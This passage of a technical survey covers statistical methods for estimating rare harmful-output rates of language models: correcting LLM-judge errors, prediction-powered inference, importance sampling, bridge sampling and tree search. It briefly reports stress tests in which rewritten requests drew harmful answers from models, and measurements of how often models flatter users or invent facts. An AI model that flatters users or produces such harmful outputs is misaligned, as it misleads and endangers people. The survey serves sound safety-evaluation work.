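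The theorem is also worded too strongly. It describes the guarantee as conditional on the calibration set, but the proof averages over the error-rate estimates from that set. If the judge flags 12 of the 500 harmless outputs, a model at the threshold passes 99% of the time. Such a set is rare, but a laboratory that reused it would repeatedly pass models that should fail.

Feng and colleagues tested the method at much higher rates. Their simulations used a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and true failure rates from 1% to 50%, with 1,000 trials each. They also used two collections of toxic and hateful comments and a set of responses from the model Alpaca-7B. False passes stayed near or below 5% throughout. With a good judge, the test passed acceptable models more often than a test on the human labels alone, but this advantage disappeared when the judge had a true-positive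 rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 50%.

Four worked examples in the paper show how much estimates from a small calibration set can vary. Each uses 25 human labels for the same classifier and judge, and the estimated false-positive rates are 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. The examples were selected because the two tests disagreed on them, so they are not typical. In the first, the high estimate led the test to accept that the classifier's error rate was below 30%, when it was 41%.

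The paper also derives when judge labels improve on human labels alone. For a threshold just above the true rate, the condition is approximately

$$(t-f)^2>t(1-t)+\frac{f(1-f)}{p}.$$

At a harmful-output rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 90%, using the judge adds power to the test only if the judge's false-positive rate is below about 0.07%. The judge in the example has a false-positive rate of 1%, so using it makes the test less powerful than ignoring it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper-Pearson limits in those cases.

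Combining an exact upper limit on $q$ with exact lower limits on $t$ and $f$, each with a third of the 5% error, gives a valid upper limit on the harmful-output rate. With 109 flags in 10,000 outputs, 5 false positives among 500 known harmless outputs and 90 flags among 100 known harmful outputs, that limit is about 1.3%. If people instead labelled 500 random outputs and found none harmful, the upper limit would be 0.6% without using a judge.

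### Limits on the judge's error rates

Since the trouble comes from poorly known error rates, an evaluator could restrict those rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the values of $p$, $t$ and $f$ that make all the observed human and judge labels most probable, while keeping $t$ and $f$ within set limits. By default, the limits are 75% Bayesian intervals computed from the calibration set with a uniform prior.

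If the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased, but narrow limits reduce variance by preventing the wild estimates that a few labels can produce. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group lowers the error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative. The gains are largest when human labels are scarce.

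Labels are scarce when harms are rare, but the default limits help little in that case. With 5 false positives in 500, the interval for $f$ runs from about 0.67% to 1.76%. Across that interval, the corrected rate falls from 0.47% to below zero, so the limits hardly narrow the answer. If a random calibration set contains no harmful output, the interval for $t$ is the middle 75% of the uniform prior, 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the judge's true value of 90%.

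The method helps more when the limits come from outside the calibration set. A developer who has checked the same judge on 100,000 harmless outputs knows its false-positive rate with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. That would be precise enough to help if the judge behaves the same way on the new model. Feng and colleagues tried similar limits in their own test and warn that wrong ones can raise the false-pass rate.

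### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids modelling the judge's errors. People label a random sample of outputs, and the estimate is

$$\hat p=\hat p_{\text{human}}+\lambda\left(\hat q_{\text{rest}}-\hat q_{\text{sample}}\right).$$

Here $\hat p_{\text{human}}$ is the share of outputs in the sample that humans labelled harmful, $\hat q_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of those same outputs that the judge flags, and $\hat q_{\text{rest}}$ is the share it flags among the others. If the judge flags too much, it does so in both groups, and the bias cancels. The original method sets the weight $\lambda$ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimizes the variance.

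Arawjo built this correction into evalstats and shows why it is needed. For yes/no labels, a judge can have a Cohen's kappa (agreement with people after allowing for chance) of 0.81, usually considered almost perfect, and uncorrected comparisons of two groups can still produce false positives about 37% of the time. In an example with 860 real student essays on four topics, the average score of six judges agreed substantially with the human raters. Tests on the raw judge scores found a highly significant difference between topics ($p = 0.0002$), but tests on the full set of human ratings found no significant difference ($p = 0.47$). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave $p = 0.31$. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

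The benefit of adding judge scores depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between judge and human labels. With $n_h$ human labels among $N$ outputs, the effective number of human labels is

$$\frac{n_h}{1-\rho^2(1-n_h/N)}.$$

Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the running example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.80 when the harmful-output rate is 50%, but only 0.07 when the rate is 0.1%. At the lower rate, its labels still match human labels on 99% of outputs, but its $\rho^2$ is low because most of its flags are false alarms. With 500 human labels and 10,000 other outputs, the best weight is about 0.08, and the judge adds as much information as 38 more human labels. A weight of 1 would more than triple the standard error relative to the human labels alone.

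Arawjo's evidence comes from much higher rates, 50% in the simulated yes/no data and 51% and 28% in the two real yes/no datasets. The software requires at least 15 human labels and the paper recommends 30, but neither number is meant for a rate of 0.1%, where 30 random outputs include no harmful ones 97% of the time.

If the human labels and the judge agree completely, the software treats the judge as perfect. In the running example, 30 labels show no disagreement 74% of the time, and the "corrected" estimate is then the raw flagged rate of about 1.1%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented errors to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative. With 30 real labels and a weight of 1, those two errors alone produce a standard error of 4.4 points. This appropriately reflects how little information 30 labels provide, but it is too large for a useful estimate of a 0.1% rate.

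### How many human labels a small rate needs

Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the harmful-output rate. Even with unlimited judge labels, estimating the corrected rate this precisely requires about 50,000 human-labelled harmless outputs if the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, or about 4,900 if it is 0.1%. Having people label 4,000 random outputs would give the same precision without a judge.

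A better plan is for people to check only the outputs the judge flags. In the example, they check all 109 flagged outputs and confirm about nine as harmful. The estimate is then the share of all outputs confirmed as harmful, divided by $t$, and doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. If $t$ is known, the standard error is 0.033 points, the same as from hand-labelling 9,000 random outputs.

To estimate how many harmful outputs the judge misses, people can also label a random one in 20 of the unflagged outputs and count each harmful one in that sample as 20. This table compares the designs for 10,000 judged outputs.

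| Design | Human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corrected rate, $t$ known | 500 | 0.51 |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 500 | 0.46 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 500 | 0.136 |
| Random outputs, no judge | 500 | 0.141 |
| All flagged and 1 in 20 unflagged | about 600 | 0.054 |
| All flagged, $t$ known | about 109 | 0.033 |

The weighting matters because standard prediction-powered inference assumes a random labelled sample. Arawjo found that non-random labelling can inflate the false-positive rate, which reached 59% in the worst simulated case. An evaluator who labels every flagged output therefore can't use those labels in the standard formula.

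False alarms now add reading time instead of reducing accuracy, so it makes sense to adjust the judge to flag more. A setting that catches 99% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would send about 510 outputs for review. Checking only flagged outputs also limits the effect of human mistakes. People who wrongly call 1% of harmless outputs harmful would add about 100 false cases if they labelled all 10,000 outputs, but only about one if they labelled the 109 flagged without this adjustment.

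The judge saves much less labelling when the evaluator has to prove that it misses few harmful outputs. In the example, the judge missed one harmful output among the 9,891 it didn't flag, and a 1-in-20 sample of those leaves it out 95% of the time. If all 495 sampled outputs are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of harmful outputs among the unflagged ones. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels, as many as a test without a judge would need to reach the same limit if it found no harmful outputs.

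Testing the judge on known harmful outputs from earlier tests gives an estimate of how many it misses with fewer human labels, about 200 in this example. If the judge flags 90 of 100 such outputs and people confirm nine harmful outputs in the new test, exact limits that split the 5% error between the two counts put the harmful-output rate below 0.21%. This assumes that the judge catches harmful outputs in the new test as often as it catches the known ones. If the known examples are unusually blatant, the true rate could be above that limit.

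## Importance sampling for rates too small to count

If a prompt produces a harmful output once in 10,000 answers, 95% of tests with 500 answers find none, and the upper confidence limit is then 0.6%, which is 60 times the true rate. Importance sampling draws the 500 answers from an altered model that produces harm often, and then corrects for the alteration. It can estimate a rate that would take millions of ordinary answers to count precisely. But a Gaussian interval around the estimate can be narrow and miss the true rate without any sign of the error in the data.

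### The weighted average

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives output $x$ to the prompt and $G(x)$ the probability that the altered model does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $n$ draws from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,h(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{G(x)}.$$

An output that the altered model produces 1,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, because

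$$E[w\,h]=\sum_x G(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{G(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)=p,$$

provided the altered model can produce every harmful output that the tested model can. Here $p$ is the rate for one prompt. Importance sampling can also search over prompts, an approach that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits to Wu and Hilton.

The ideal altered model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single draw would give the exact value of $p$. The altered model therefore has to produce harmful outputs more often and in the right mix.

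Long outputs make this difficult because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the altered model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 3% lower than the tested model does, the answer's weight is about 440.

### Accuracy on real models

Angell and colleagues applied the method to the five models and 313 requests from their repeated-sampling test. For each model, they built a family of altered versions and used 10% of the requests to choose one. They then drew 1,000 answers per request from the altered model and compared the weighted estimates with counts from 10,000 answers by the original model. Most estimates were close to the counts.

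They also estimated how often two of the models flatter users or invent facts, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain counting at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare. Overall, they report matching the plain counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

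A separate check supports the high estimates. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the rewrite with the highest estimated rate and drew 100 ordinary answers to it from the tested model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewrites, compared with 11% of the original requests.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers contain one harmful output on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a count of zero. Among the remaining requests with that true rate, the plain count would be 58% too high on average. A count of one has a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so comparing an estimate with the count for a single request can't reveal an error of a factor of two.

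Some estimates are far too small to check by counting. For one request, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, while rewrites of the same request had estimated rates of 0.15% and 14%. The first two rates may really be that low, or the altered model may rarely produce the kind of harmful answer that the tested model would give.

### The Berry-Esseen ratio for weighted outputs

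Each draw contributes a score $Y=w\,h$ instead of 0 or 1. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $\sigma^2=E[w^2h]-p^2$, so the moment ratio in the Berry-Esseen bound becomes $\rho=E|Y-p|^3/\sigma^3$.

Suppose a share $a$ of the altered model's outputs is harmful and these all have the same weight, which must be $p/a$. The score is then a yes/no variable multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels in the ratio, leaving the same expression as for plain counting, with $a$ in place of $p$. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the true rate $p$, and a rarer harm doesn't worsen the normal approximation as long as the altered model still produces it often.

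L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, call this "bounded normal approximation", meaning that $\rho$ stays bounded as the event becomes rarer. They credit the condition to Tuffin's *Bounded normal approximation in simulations of highly reliable Markovian systems*, which studied failures in machines with redundant parts. In that setting, the condition is stricter than requiring the standard error to stay proportional to the rate, so an estimator can look efficient and still have unreliable intervals.

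When weights differ, the largest possible weight $w_{\max}$ limits the ratio. No score is further than $w_{\max}$ from the mean, so $E|Y-p|^3\le w_{\max}\sigma^2$ and

$$\frac{0.4690\,\rho}{\sqrt n}\le 0.4690\,\frac{w_{\max}/n}{\sigma/\sqrt n}.$$

The fraction on the right is the most one draw can add to the estimate, in standard errors. If that maximum is several standard errors, this limit guarantees nothing.

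With 500 draws and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the favourable case is that half of the draws are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. The ratio is then 1, and Schulz's constant gives a bound of 0.018. The standard error is 4.5% of the rate, and plain counting would need five million answers to match it. The interval typically runs from about 0.0091% to 0.0109%. It is a rescaled Wald interval for a rate of one half, and its coverage is between 94% and 95%.

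### A type of harm that the altered model rarely produces

Suppose instead that the tested model's harmful outputs are of two equally common types. The altered model produces the first type in half of its draws, with a weight of 0.0001, and the second in one draw in 1,000, with a weight of 0.05. The second type is then 20 times as common as in the tested model, but 61% of 500-draw tests still miss it ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$).

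The table assumes exactly 250 draws of the first type. The true rate is 0.0100%.

| Draws of the second type | Probability | Estimate | 95% Gaussian interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0.0050% | 0.0046% to 0.0054% |
| 1 | 30.3% | 0.0150% | −0.0046% to 0.0346% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.0250% | −0.0026% to 0.0526% |

In most tests the interval is narrow and centred on half the true rate. The interval contains the true rate in 39% of tests, and almost all the intervals that miss it are too low. The estimate is still unbiased because occasional high results balance the many low ones.

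The moment ratio is 31.5, almost the same as for counting a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the Berry-Esseen bound is 0.66. The Gaussian interval's reliability depends on the expected number of draws of the second type, which is 0.5 here. The evaluator would need 2,995 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing that type at least once.

This poor design looks efficient if judged by its variance alone. Its true standard error is 71% of the rate, which plain counting would need about 20,000 answers to match. A design can therefore need 40 times fewer samples and still produce an interval that usually misses the true rate. A plain count from 500 answers is far less precise, but if none of them is harmful, its upper limit of 0.6% is correct.

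### Which checks reveal the missing type

An evaluator can compute several diagnostics from the same 500 draws. One is the effective number of harmful draws, which is the square of the sum of the harmful outputs' weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the actual number of harmful draws when they all have the same weight.

| Check | Second type never drawn | Second type drawn once |
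|---|---:|---:|
| Standard error as a share of the estimate | 4.5% | 67% |
| Largest share of the estimate from one draw | 0.4% | 67% |
| Effective harmful draws | 250 | 2.3 |
| Berry-Esseen bound with estimated moments | 0.02 | 0.47 |

All four checks work if and only if the second type appears at least once. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the estimated variance is a flawed test of convergence in general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance. This sample size doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are, but the sample size needed for convergence can be arbitrarily large.

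They propose using the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over repeated runs, with a threshold such as 1%. In their counterexample, one of $N$ equally likely draws carries about half of the target probability. With many draws, but far fewer than $N$, the share looks small even though the estimate is wrong. The second type of harm creates the same problem. Ten runs of 500 draws would detect this harm more than 99% of the time, but would miss it 95% of the time if the altered model produced it only once in 100,000 draws.

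For a harmful-output rate, this check should use only the harmful draws. In the example, harmless outputs have weights of about 2, so even the heavy harmful output makes up only 0.01% of the total weight across all 500 draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the required number of draws is roughly $e^L$, where $L$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the tested model's harmful outputs differ from the altered model's outputs. Angell and colleagues choose their altered model by minimizing an estimate of this divergence. In the two-type example, $e^L$ is only 22, yet 500 draws are not enough. The rule requires the logarithms of the weights to cluster around their average, but here they form two distant groups. The theorem's full error bound accounts for this and, at 11,180 draws, limits the average error to 21% of the rate.

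Estimating the divergence from draws doesn't solve the problem either, since a type of harmful output that never appears adds nothing to the estimate. But if evaluators have harmful answers to the same prompt from ordinary sampling or user reports, they can compute the weights of those answers without waiting for the altered model to produce them. A weight of 0.05 would stand out when the other harmful outputs have weights of 0.0001. Using several altered models also helps if they tend to produce different kinds of harmful output.

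A proven upper bound $B$ on the weights of harmful outputs would give a valid upper limit on the rate. The evaluator could count each harmful draw with probability $w/B$, which makes the count binomial with rate $p/B$, so an exact limit applies. With $B=0.05$ and a count of zero, the upper limit is 0.03%, safely above the true rate. But the evaluator has to know that the bound also holds for harmful outputs that nobody has seen.

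The judge can cause the opposite error. In the favourable case, one false alarm on an output with a weight of 2 adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, or 40 times the true rate. The largest-share check flags that output because it supplies about 98% of the estimate, and a person can then read it and see that it is harmless.

### A guarantee without a limit on the weights

Bridge sampling avoids the problem of large weights by using draws from two distributions and limiting each draw's contribution to a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians mostly use it to compare Bayesian models, but it can also estimate a harmful-output rate. One set of draws would consist of harmful outputs from the tested model, and the other of outputs from the altered model. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts which set each draw came from, and the regression's intercept gives the estimate.

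Micaletto (2026), in *Overlap, Not Moments*, proves a Berry-Esseen bound for this estimator. The error in $\log\hat p$, divided by its theoretical standard error, has a distribution within

$$\frac{3.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

of the normal. With $N$ draws in total, half from each distribution,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac N4\,I(1-I),\qquad I=\sum_x\frac{2F(x)G(x)}{F(x)+G(x)},$$

where $F(x)=P(x)h(x)/p$ is the distribution of the tested model's harmful outputs. The overlap $I$ is 0 if the two distributions share no outputs and 1 if they are identical. The theorem requires independent draws from both distributions and some overlap, but the weights can be unbounded and even have infinite variance.

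With 500 draws from each distribution, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 56 in the favourable case and 63 in the two-type case, so the bounds are 0.42 and 0.39. The altered model still rarely produces one of the two types, but this no longer matters much because that type makes up half of the tested model's harmful outputs. The bridge estimate's standard error in the two-type case is about 6% of the rate, compared with 71% for importance sampling.

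The bound is loose and falls to 0.05 only when $n_{\text{eff}}$ reaches 3,844. In Micaletto's continuous examples, 95% intervals came within one percentage point of their stated coverage once $n_{\text{eff}}$ was at least 3.7. Micaletto recommends treating estimates with a measured $n_{\text{eff}}$ below 10 as suspect.

For rare harms, the first set of draws is hard to obtain. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 500 independent harmful outputs from the tested model takes about five million ordinary answers, and counting the harmful ones would already estimate the rate with a standard error of 4.5% of the rate. A Markov chain that moves from one harmful output to another could produce them with less computation, but its draws are correlated, and Micaletto's bound for that case has a much larger constant. If the chain never reached the second type, the estimate would again be close to half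 the true rate. Micaletto proves that some errors of this kind are undetectable from the bridge output alone.

### Adding up exact probabilities

The tree search by Nazeri and colleagues expands the partial answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. As soon as one does, the search adds its exact probability to a running total, which is a lower limit on the harmful-output rate. This limit has no sampling error, so it needs no normal approximation or confidence level. It can only rise as the search continues, and it stays valid, though lower than it could be, if the search misses a type of harm.

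The method assumes that an answer with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. Scoring by a list of forbidden words satisfies this assumption, and three of the paper's four experiments did this. A judge that scores complete answers may violate it, for example by marking as harmless an answer that starts to comply and then refuses.

Stopping at a harmful beginning matters because any single complete answer has a tiny probability. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 80%, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 in $10^{20}$. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the lower limits in the four experiments ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. Clopper-Pearson upper limits from the same budget were between 3.8% and 28%, so the true rate remained uncertain by at least four orders of magnitude.

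The search gives no upper limit on the harmful-output rate, since any unexplored answer might be harmful. Adding up the probabilities of harmless complete answers would in principle provide one, but showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require the search to cover at least 99.99% of the total probability. The method can therefore prove that a model's rate is above a very low threshold but not that it is below one.

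Importance sampling and the tree search require the tested model's token probabilities, which an outside evaluator with only a chat interface doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also need the model's weights to build the altered version. They tested single answers from models without a separate reasoning stage. For a reasoning model, the importance weight has to include the reasoning tokens. If the altered and tested models' token probabilities differ by 0.1% in the same direction at every token, the weight changes by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens.

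In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose a method that samples only from the tested model, so it doesn't need an altered one. The method periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. A type of harm whose early text looks innocent could therefore still receive too few samples.
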